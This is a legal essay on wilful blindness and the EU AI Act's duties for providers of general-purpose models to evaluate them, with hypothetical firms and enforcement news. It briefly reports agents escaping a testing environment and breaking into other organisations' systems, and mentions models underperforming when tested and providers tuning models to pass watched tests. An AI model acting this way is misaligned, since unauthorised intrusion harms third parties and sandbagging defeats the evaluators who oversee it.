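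Browning drew on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under that section, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. The person need not have tried to avoid learning the truth.

Anthony Kennedy, then a circuit judge, dissented in *Jewell* because the jury had not been told that the defendant must have been aware of a high probability that he was carrying drugs. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico, and who decides to take it home without finding out what is inside. The child has a conscious purpose not to learn the truth, but he is innocent unless he is aware that the package very probably contains drugs.

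*Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* requires both the belief that Kennedy found missing in *Jewell* and the avoidance that the Model Penal Code leaves out. It was a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied all but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked an American lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha was liable for encouraging its American customers to infringe only if it knew that their sales infringed a patent.

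The lower court had asked whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court considered this test too weak, since a reckless person also disregards a known risk. But it found that the evidence met the stricter test. Pentalpha's president held many US patents and chose to copy a model sold abroad, which would not usually carry US patent markings. Justice Alito could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to allow the company to deny knowledge later.

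Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again. He wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court was approving the doctrine for criminal cases without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. Federal courts have since used the two-part test in criminal cases, as he expected.

It is less clear whether failing to look counts as a deliberate action. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), the Seventh Circuit considered a landlord, Nicholas Janis, who had rented a house to gamblers and shown no curiosity about what they did there. Judge Richard Posner held that the jury should not have received a wilful blindness instruction, because Janis had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. Posner worried that such instructions encourage juries to convict people who were merely negligent.

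### Two executives who skipped the test

Suppose Hale runs a varnish firm that must by law test its fumes. Her toxicologist emails her that the new solvent very probably scars lungs and that Tuesday's test will confirm it. Hale cancels the test and tells the toxicologist not to put such things in writing. Moss runs a competing firm that uses the same solvent. He has never heard of the testing duty, and it has never occurred to him that the fumes might be harmful. Both firms' varnishes injure customers, and prosecutors charge Hale and Moss with knowingly selling harmful varnish.

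Hale is probably guilty. If she believed the toxicologist, she was aware of a high probability of harm, and cancelling the test was a deliberate action to avoid confirming it. She could say she thought the toxicologist was an alarmist, and if the jury thinks that might be true, she avoids conviction under both the Model Penal Code and *Global-Tech*.

The testing duty helps the prosecution mainly with Hale's motive. Without it, she could say that she skipped an optional test to save money. If she knew that the law required the test, that explanation is less believable, because she was risking a penalty to save a laboratory fee. The duty also makes it harder to describe her conduct as a mere lack of curiosity, like that of the landlord in *Giovannetti*.

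But the duty to test doesn't prove that she believed the varnish was dangerous. Every varnish maker has that duty, even if its varnish is harmless, so the duty is almost no evidence of what her test would have found. Without the toxicologist's e-mail, prosecutors could show only that she knowingly broke the testing law.

Moss is not guilty of the knowledge offence, because he had no belief about the fumes and did not avoid finding out about them. The testing duty is good evidence that he was negligent, since a careful executive finds out what the law requires of the business. It is evidence of awareness only if it brought some information to his attention. If he had read a letter from the regulator explaining that solvents of this type had scarred workers' lungs, prosecutors could argue that he suspected a danger.

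| State of mind of the executive | "Knowing" under the Model Penal Code | Wilfully blind under *Global-Tech* |
|---|---|---|
| Believes harm is very likely and cancels the test | Yes | Yes |
| Believes harm is very likely but never arranges a test | Yes | Disputed |
| Thinks harm is possible but unlikely and cancels the test to save money | No | No |
| Never thinks about the fumes or the test | No | No |

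A testing duty might make a difference in the second row. Criminal law often treats an omission as equivalent to an act when the person had a legal duty to act, so a prosecutor could reasonably argue that failing to arrange a required test is a deliberate action to avoid the truth. But the executive must still have failed deliberately, so the argument would not cover one who meant to arrange the test and forgot.

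### Are wilfully ignorant people as culpable as knowing ones?

Browning's claim that deliberate ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable has produced a large philosophical literature. The argument for convicting Hale of a knowledge offence runs as follows:

1. A person who does something harmful while wilfully ignorant of the danger is as culpable as one who does it knowingly.
2. If two people are equally culpable for the same act, the law may convict them of the same offence.
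3. The law may therefore convict a wilfully ignorant person of an offence that requires knowledge.

Douglas Husak and Craig Callender attacked both premises in a 1994 article in the *Wisconsin Law Review*. They accepted that some wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, but denied that all of them are. They also argued that the second premise conflicts with the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only what a statute has made criminal. A very reckless killer may be as wicked as a deliberate one, but that doesn't allow a court to convict him of intentional killing. Likewise, if the statute requires knowledge and Hale didn't have it, a court can't convict her on the ground that she is as culpable as someone who did.

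A legislature can answer the legality objection by enacting the Model Penal Code's definition, since the statute then gives fair warning. Federal law has no such general definition, so the objection still applies there. But enacting the definition doesn't settle the first premise.

David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) makes that premise depend on why the person avoided the truth. Luban calls some such people foxes and others ostriches. A fox means to go ahead whatever the truth is, and avoids learning it so as to have a defence later. An ostrich can't face the truth, but might well have done the right thing if forced to confront it. If Hale would have sold the varnish even after a bad result, she is a fox, and at least as culpable as an executive who read the report and sold it anyway. She is perhaps more culpable, because she also schemed to escape responsibility. If she would have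 withdrawn the varnish, she is weak and cowardly, but it is hard to call her as culpable as the executive who knew. Luban's distinction is persuasive as ethics but awkward for a court to apply, because the court would have to establish what Hale would have done with information she never had.

Gideon Yaffe, in *The Point of Mens Rea* (2018), offers a way round this. He argues that knowledge matters because a person who causes harm knowingly shows how little weight they give to other people's interests, and that failing to inquire can show the same thing. A simplified calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose that Hale's firm will make a profit of $100,000 on the varnish. If the fumes are toxic, they will do harm worth $1,000,000 to customers. Let *w* be the weight that Hale gives to a dollar of harm to customers compared with a dollar of her own. If she knows that the fumes are toxic, she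 sells only if

100,000 > 1,000,000*w*, so *w* < 0.1.

A knowing sale therefore shows that she values a dollar of harm to her customers at less than ten cents. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the fumes are toxic and could run a free and perfectly accurate test. If she tests and sells only safe varnish, she expects to make $50,000. If she skips the test and sells, the value to her is 100,000 − 500,000*w*. She prefers to skip it only if

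100,000 − 500,000*w* > 50,000, so again *w* < 0.1.

Skipping a free test thus shows the same lack of concern as selling with knowledge. If the test costs $10,000, the limit rises slightly, to 0.12. But if the executive thinks there is only a 1% chance of toxicity, the limit rises to 1.1, so even someone who cares as much about customers as about herself might skip the test. This is a good reason for courts to require belief in a high probability, since skipping an expensive test when suspicion is weak is only weak evidence about a person's character.

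A testing duty changes these figures. If Hale expects to pay a $10,000 fine for skipping the $10,000 test, she saves nothing by skipping it, and the limit falls back to 0.1 even when her suspicion is only 1%. On this reasoning, a known and enforced duty makes it easier to argue that someone who skips a test is as culpable as someone who knows the result. But the calculation assumes that the person weighed the options. Moss made no choice about testing, so his failure to test is not evidence of how much he cares about his customers.

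In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch argues that people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before doing something risky. A wilfully ignorant person breaches this duty as well as taking a risk with others, and if the breach is serious enough, the two wrongs together can be as culpable as acting with knowledge. This does not apply if the person had a good reason not to look. For example, a postal worker may strongly suspect that a sealed parcel contains drugs but deliver it unopened because the law forbids opening it. The worker has no duty to look, so staying ignorant adds nothing to any blame for delivering it.

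Sarch's account suggests that a statutory testing duty makes Hale more culpable, because she cannot claim that investigating the fumes was someone else's job. The duty adds much less to the culpability of Moss, whose breach was careless. Sarch and Yaffe therefore both give some support to treating a person who knowingly breaks a testing duty as severely as one who knew the result. Neither account justifies a deeming rule, which would extend that treatment to everyone who breaks the duty.

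### Offences that do not require knowledge

The most direct way for a legislature to punish people like Moss is to make it a crime not to test. Under section 7 of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who refuses without reasonable excuse to give the police a specimen of breath, blood or urine commits an offence. The court does not treat the driver as having been over the alcohol limit. But someone who refuses after driving faces the same maximum of six months in prison as a drunk driver, and normally the same minimum ban of a year, so refusing brings little advantage.

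US medicines law reaches a similar result by treating an untested drug as a defective one. A drug is legally "adulterated" if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, which under federal regulations includes laboratory testing of each batch. Shipping an adulterated drug is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, whatever the maker knew and even if the batch was pure.

Legislatures can also punish negligence explicitly. The US Clean Water Act sets lower penalties for polluting a river negligently than for doing so knowingly. Edward Hanousek supervised work on an Alaskan railway beside an oil pipeline and left a stretch of the pipeline unprotected. In 1994, while he was off duty, a contractor's digger hit it and spilled oil into the Skagway River. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and six-month prison sentence in 1999, holding that ordinary negligence was enough.

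Judges sometimes require more than constructive knowledge even when a criminal statute appears to accept it. Federal drug law punishes people who distribute certain chemicals "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use them to make illegal drugs. The second phrase looks like constructive knowledge, but the Tenth Circuit has read it as requiring something close to actual knowledge.

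The responsible corporate officer doctrine is the most demanding rule for executives. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about the Baltimore problem. In 1972 they still found signs of rodents in Baltimore. Park said he had asked a subordinate to deal with it and did not see what more he could usefully have done. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

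In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. It held that food and drug law gives executives a duty to prevent violations and "a positive duty to seek out and remedy violations when they occur". The prosecution must prove that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Executives can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, but not that they were unaware of it.

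Park knew about the rodents, so his case is a mild application of the rule. Courts applied it more harshly after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, in which eggs from Quality Egg in Iowa made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Tests of hens and barns had repeatedly found the bacterium, but the company did not test its eggs or divert them from the market until July of that year. Prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence that the owner, Austin DeCoster, or his son Peter knew the eggs were contaminated. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison. A divided federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

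If the same doctrine applied to varnish, Moss would be guilty even though he never thought about the fumes. The drawback is that the law could imprison someone who made no conscious choice to do wrong. Legislators usually limit the harm by keeping the maximum sentence low. Under food and drug law, for example, a first offence is a felony only if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead.

Similar proposals exist for AI. The EU AI Act relies on fines to enforce its duties on general-purpose models, but Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues for strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what the developer knew.

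### Civil and criminal penalties for the same late report

Under US consumer product law, failing to report a dangerous product immediately can lead to a civil or criminal penalty. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a "knowing" failure leads to a civil penalty, while a criminal penalty requires a failure that is "knowing and willful". The wider definition of "knowing", which includes what a reasonable person would have known, applies only to the civil penalty, so prosecutors can't rely on it. "Willful" ordinarily means that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful.

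Criminal cases over late reporting of product hazards are recent. Amendments to the Consumer Product Safety Act (CPSA) in 2008 made late reporting subject to criminal penalties, including for individual directors, officers and agents, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025). The first executives to face trial were Charley Loh and Simon Chu, part-owners of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from the Chinese manufacturer Gree. The manufacturer's recalls eventually covered dehumidifiers linked to more than 450 reported fires.

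The Justice Department's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) summarises the prosecutors' strong evidence of actual knowledge. By July 2012, Loh knew that some of the dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. He and Chu circulated the Commission's recall handbook to other officers and discussed the civil and criminal liability they could face for withholding information. In September, they met the manufacturer's representatives and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Over the next six months, they received more reports of fires, outside test results confirming serious hazards, and a warning from their own lawyer that they had to report. They kept selling the machines with false safety certifications and did not report until March and April 2013.

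Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the Commission, failure to report, and wire fraud. In November 2023, after a six-day trial, the jury convicted them of the first two charges and acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). The government asked for ten years in prison for each man, and the defence asked for probation. On 16 June 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Each man's prison terms on the two counts run concurrently. The defendants' knowledge also affected their sentences, because Fischer increased the guideline range for their awareness of a risk of death or serious injury. Both men appealed against their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, according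 to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025), and the appeals appear to be undecided.

The Gree companies had already paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 for the same late report. The Commission could have sought that penalty even if nobody at the companies had understood the complaints, as long as a reasonable firm would have. If Loh and Chu had never read the fire reports, the companies could still have faced the penalty, but the two men could have faced prison only if other evidence showed that they knew of the hazard, or that they strongly suspected it and left the reports unread for that reason.

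Civil penalties remain a common outcome. In August 2026, a treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately, according to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of air conditioners that caught fire, agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million and then pleaded guilty to the crime of wilfully failing to report, for which a court fined it another $8 million in April 2026. According to the charge described in the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*, the company told the CPSC in 2010 that it was aware of two fires when it knew of at least 16. The Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) attributes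 the criminal charge to that false statement. The offence was the failure to report, so the statement probably mattered as evidence that the company had not simply overlooked the fires.

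## What the EU AI Act requires providers to find out, and what it punishes

The European Commission can fine the provider of an AI model for skipping a required evaluation. It doesn't have to show that anyone knew, or should have known, that the model was dangerous. US prosecutors had a harder task with the importers whose dehumidifiers and air conditioners caught fire, because a conviction required evidence of what people at those companies knew.

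The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, under special rules mentioned in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

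*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the articles on when providers of general-purpose models must notify the Commission and what they must evaluate, or the article on fines.

Suppose a Dutch company called Veldkamp trains a large language model and releases it in the EU. The model can help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, but Veldkamp never tests for this, and nobody at the company suspects it.

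### Which models a provider must evaluate

Only the provider of a model with systemic risk has a duty to evaluate it. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic).

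A provider can work this figure out before training begins. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. If Veldkamp's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25.

The Act therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but it does not treat Veldkamp as knowing anything about viruses. Veldkamp can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. A provider that has tested nothing will find this difficult, much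 as an American buyer who never investigated a contaminated site can't use the innocent-buyer defence.

A model below the threshold still belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as a well-designed smaller model might. But the duty to evaluate binds only providers whose models are already in the class, so the provider of a smaller model has no express duty to run the tests that would show whether its model belongs there. The provider could hardly claim to have been reasonably ignorant if its model matches the leading models on public benchmarks, but if nobody has compared them, its ignorance may be genuine and hard to criticise. The Commission can fill this gap by designating the model as part of the class.

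### Two weeks to notify the Commission

The provider must notify the Commission when its model qualifies. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the deadline at two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition depends on actual awareness, which is unusual in this part of the Act.

Suppose Veldkamp's training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, so that the model passes 10^25 operations on day 42. If the engineers calculate the total on the first day, Veldkamp must notify the Commission by day 14. If nobody does the calculation, the deadline is day 56, two weeks after the model passes the threshold, even if Veldkamp doesn't know it has passed. Skipping the calculation therefore gives Veldkamp six more weeks.

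Even those six weeks depend on the unlikely assumption that Veldkamp did not know earlier that its model would pass the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act points out that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission likewise tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. An engineer at Veldkamp who reserved the chips would almost certainly know, and the Commission could impute that knowledge to the company.

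Capabilities are harder to predict than computing power. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week period starts when a model meets either the compute threshold or the test of high-impact capabilities. The provider of a smaller model could meet the capabilities test without noticing. It would still miss the deadline, and would have to argue that its mistake was not negligent.

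### The duty to evaluate

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document it.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
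- Keep track of serious incidents, and report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The first is a testing duty in the full sense, because Veldkamp owes it before there are any complaints or other reasons to worry.

Article 55 does not state when the evaluation must take place. *Recital 114* says that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and should then go on assessing and mitigating risks throughout the model's life. A recital explains an EU law and helps courts to interpret it, but can't create a duty by itself. This one supports the natural reading of Article 55, which is that the evaluation must come before release, because a provider can hardly mitigate a risk at release if it plans to look for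 the risk afterwards. Veldkamp was therefore probably in breach from the day it released the model.

The duty to assess risks is broader than the duty to test, and its limits are vaguer. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on areas such as public health and security. A provider might argue that it didn't have to assess a danger that no reasonable developer could have foreseen. That argument won't help Veldkamp, because developers have worried for years that models might help people make biological weapons.

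Providers must "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. The definition of a serious incident covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a customer in Lisbon uses Veldkamp's model to poison someone, Veldkamp may never find out. The reporting duty alone appears to leave more room for ignorance, because Veldkamp cannot report a poisoning it has not heard of. But if it has no system for receiving complaints or noticing news reports, it breaches the duty to keep track, and the Commission does not need to prove that anybody at the company had heard about the poisoning.

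### What the Code of Practice adds

The phrase "state of the art" does not specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed, although Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

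Under the chapter, a provider carries out a full assessment of systemic risk before it releases a model. It runs lighter evaluations earlier, at points it sets in advance, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. After release, it must also revisit the assessment if something, such as a new way of getting round the model's safeguards, undermines the conclusion that the risks were acceptable.

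The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories can choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and trials that compare how well people do with and without the model's help. Evaluators must make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, consider what a determined misuser could achieve with it, and guard against the model performing below its ability because it is being tested. Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when they have looked for a qualified one and found none.

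This would make the missing result easier to establish in Veldkamp's case. If the company had signed the Code, an investigator could point to biological weapons as a risk it had undertaken to examine, and to a short list of methods it might have used. Without the Code, the two sides could argue at length about whether a state-of-the-art evaluation that month would have included a virology test.

The Code does not have the force of law, as the July 2026 amendments confirmed. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. It now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The recitals to the amending regulation describe the codes as having "limited legal effect" and add that they do not grant a presumption of conformity, so the Commission does not have to presume that a provider complies with the Act, even if the provider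 follows the Code in full.

Breaking the Code is also not an infringement in itself, but a provider that has run no evaluation cannot demonstrate compliance by either route that Article 55 allows. Signatories may rely on a code to demonstrate that they have met their duties, and everyone else must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### Does the Act contain a deeming rule?

The Act imposes a duty to carry out a particular inquiry, which is the first premise of the argument for attributing knowledge. It does not contain the fourth premise, a rule that treats a provider that skipped an evaluation as knowing what the evaluation would have shown.

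This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the legislature used presumptions and deeming rules for other purposes. One is the 10^25 threshold. Another is a paragraph that the July 2026 amendments added to Article 42, under which certain high-risk systems that meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. That rule concerns compliance and benefits the provider, but its drafters could have written a rule about knowledge in the same words.

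The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the closest the AI Act comes to a constructive knowledge rule. It helps define which risks a provider must deal with. The Commission could sensibly argue that a provider could reasonably have foreseen whatever a required evaluation would have revealed. American product liability law similarly treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. But in the AI Act, the phrase widens the provider's duty without establishing a mental state that another rule could use against Veldkamp.

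The amendments use foreseeability in a similar way in a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has put reasonable safeguards in place. The provider of an image generator can't avoid the ban by showing that it never checked. The rule covers deliberate ignorance without attributing knowledge to the provider, because it applies regardless of what the provider knew.

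The table sorts the main phrases in the rules on general-purpose models by whether a provider's ignorance makes a difference.

| Provision | What it depends on | Does ignorance help the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^25 operations (Article 51) | Objective fact | No |
| High-impact capabilities in a smaller model (Article 51) | Objective fact that may take testing to discover | It may show that a failure to notify was not negligent |
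| "Becomes known that it will be met" (Article 52) | Actual awareness | Only until the model meets the requirement |
| Model evaluation (Article 55) | Objective duty | No |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks (Article 55) | Objective duty, partly limited by foreseeability | Only for effects that were not reasonably foreseeable and have not occurred |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents (Article 55) | Objective duty to keep track, and to report what comes to light | Only if the provider was keeping track properly |

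Veldkamp's ignorance about viruses does not help it in any row, but the Act doesn't treat Veldkamp as having known the result of the test it skipped.

### Fines for intentional or negligent infringement

The Commission still has to show some fault before it can fine Veldkamp. Under *Article 101* of the Act, it may fine a provider that has "intentionally or negligently" infringed the relevant provisions. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million risks a fine of up to 7.5% of its turnover.

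The same maximum fine applies to a provider that fails to answer a request for documents or information or answers it misleadingly, ignores measures the Commission has requested, or refuses the Commission access to the model. Suppose the AI Office asks Veldkamp for its virology results. If Veldkamp truthfully replies that it has none because it never ran the test, it does not break the rule on information, but it comes close to admitting that it broke Article 55. If it falsely claims to have run the test, it commits another infringement, one as easy to prove as the varnish firm's false certificate to the navy.

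In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. Article 101 does not list what the provider knew about the model's dangers. Nor does it list whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, which authorities must consider for most other fines under the Act. But "gravity" is broad enough to include the provider's state of mind. An e-mail at Veldkamp cancelling the virology test because the result might delay the launch would very likely increase the fine. A finding that Veldkamp should have known about the danger would add less, since it would mostly repeat that the company had not done its evaluation.

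Veldkamp has the right to respond before the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and lets it submit evidence. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops, so a provider that goes on selling an unevaluated model probably can't wait for the time to run out. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

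### When a provider "could not be unaware" of its breach

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted "intentionally or negligently" in Article 101, but it addressed the same standard in data-protection law in two rulings of 5 December 2023.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), Berlin's data-protection authority fined a large property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data, including financial details, in an archive that did not let staff delete it once it was no longer needed. A Berlin court ended the proceedings because the authority had not traced the infringement to an identified person at the company. In *NVSC* (C-683/21), Lithuania's data-protection authority fined the National Public Health Centre €12,000 over a mobile app for tracking people exposed to Covid-19. The centre denied responsibility for the app, which a private company had developed.

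In both cases, the Court rejected strict liability and held that an authority may impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But it set the standard of fault low, allowing an authority to fine an organisation that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the organisation did not know it was breaking the data-protection regulation. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court held that a company's managers need not have taken part in the infringement or known about it. In *NVSC*, it held that an authority may fine an organisation for what a contractor did with data on its behalf.

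The reasoning probably carries over to the AI Act. The Court took its formula from competition law, under which the Commission fines companies for acting "intentionally or negligently", and Article 101 of the Act uses the same words for fines that the Commission imposes. In one of the competition cases, *Schenker* (2013), companies had fixed freight prices in Austria after a law firm advised them that their arrangement was lawful. The Court held that this mistake did not protect them from a fine. Astra, the maker of the anaesthetic Xylocaine, had unsuccessfully offered much the same excuse in Pennsylvania.

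If the Court applies the formula to Veldkamp, it is fairly clear that the company could not be unaware that its conduct infringes the Act. Veldkamp knows that it trained a very large model and released it without evaluating it for systemic risks, and evaluation is the Act's best-known requirement for such models. The Commission would not need to identify the manager who left the evaluation out of the schedule.

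The formula is harder to apply to a provider that did some testing. Suppose Veldkamp gave its model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology but did not test whether it helped novices with a practical task. Experts might disagree about whether this met the state of the art at the time, and a provider could reasonably be unaware that it had fallen short. A signatory to the Code would find it harder to argue that it was reasonably unaware, because the Code describes what it should have done. The requirement of fault therefore gives much more protection to a provider that makes an honest mistake about how to test than to one that does not test at all.

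These rulings concern awareness of the breach. The property company could not be unaware that it was storing old tenant files without good reason, and the Court did not have to ask whether it knew that this would harm anyone. Likewise, Veldkamp could not be unaware that it had skipped its evaluation, but it may still have been unaware of what its model can do for an amateur virologist. The conclusion about the breach would be the same if the model were harmless, so the phrase "could not be unaware" does not prove that Veldkamp knew of the danger.

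The duty to mitigate risks does link the two kinds of awareness, because a company can hardly be aware that it is failing to mitigate a danger unless it has some idea that the danger exists. If the Commission accused Veldkamp of negligently leaving the virus risk unmitigated, it would have to argue that a careful provider would have found the risk, and probably also show what an evaluation would have revealed. It can avoid this difficulty by charging Veldkamp with failing to evaluate, which carries the same maximum fine.

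### The Commission's power to run the test itself

The Commission can also find out what the missing result would have been by evaluating the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office may do this after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives. It may evaluate a model when the information it has obtained from the provider is insufficient to judge whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

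Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes requests for information as the foundation of enforcement, with evaluations available when the answers are insufficient. A provider that skipped its own evaluation will usually have too little information to give, which helps give the AI Office grounds to do the testing itself.

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards. For the evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. Under the procedural rules of July 2026, it may also demand access to the model's weights (the parameters produced by training) and the same levels of access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what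 the evaluators are doing, because a provider that could watch the test might adjust the model to pass it.

A skipped model evaluation is easier to make up than many other skipped tests, because if Veldkamp has kept the original weights, evaluators can run exactly the model that it released. But methods of bringing out a model's abilities improve quickly, so a test in 2028 might reveal a danger that the best methods of 2026 would have missed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by using only methods that were available at release. A provider that has updated its model several times might also dispute whether it must produce the old version, because Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" without mentioning earlier versions.

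Suppose the AI Office tests the model and finds that it can help an amateur produce a virus. Once Veldkamp receives this result, it has actual knowledge of the danger, so no deeming rule is needed for anything it does afterwards. The finding is also evidence of what an earlier evaluation would have shown, but Veldkamp can still truthfully say that it did not know before then.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before its case ends, which can include keeping a model off the market. It must first make a preliminary finding of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

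The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems, meaning the products built on models. It now supervises many of the systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as with most leading chatbots. It can inspect the provider's premises in the EU, question staff and order the company to retain documents. These powers concern the system's compliance, and the amendments do not extend them to Article 55 duties about the model. An inspector lawfully examining a chatbot might still come across an e-mail about a cancelled evaluation.

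### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has not announced any fines for providers of general-purpose models, but it has begun asking providers for information. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the first requests in two speeches that October. The requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The questions about external evaluation are the most relevant to skipped tests, since a provider would have to say whether anyone independent had examined its model.

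The AI Office has also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) had escaped its testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Anthropic reported that one of its models had entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. The AI Office sent the requests because it was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered.

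Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing to open investigations into both companies that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Each request restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

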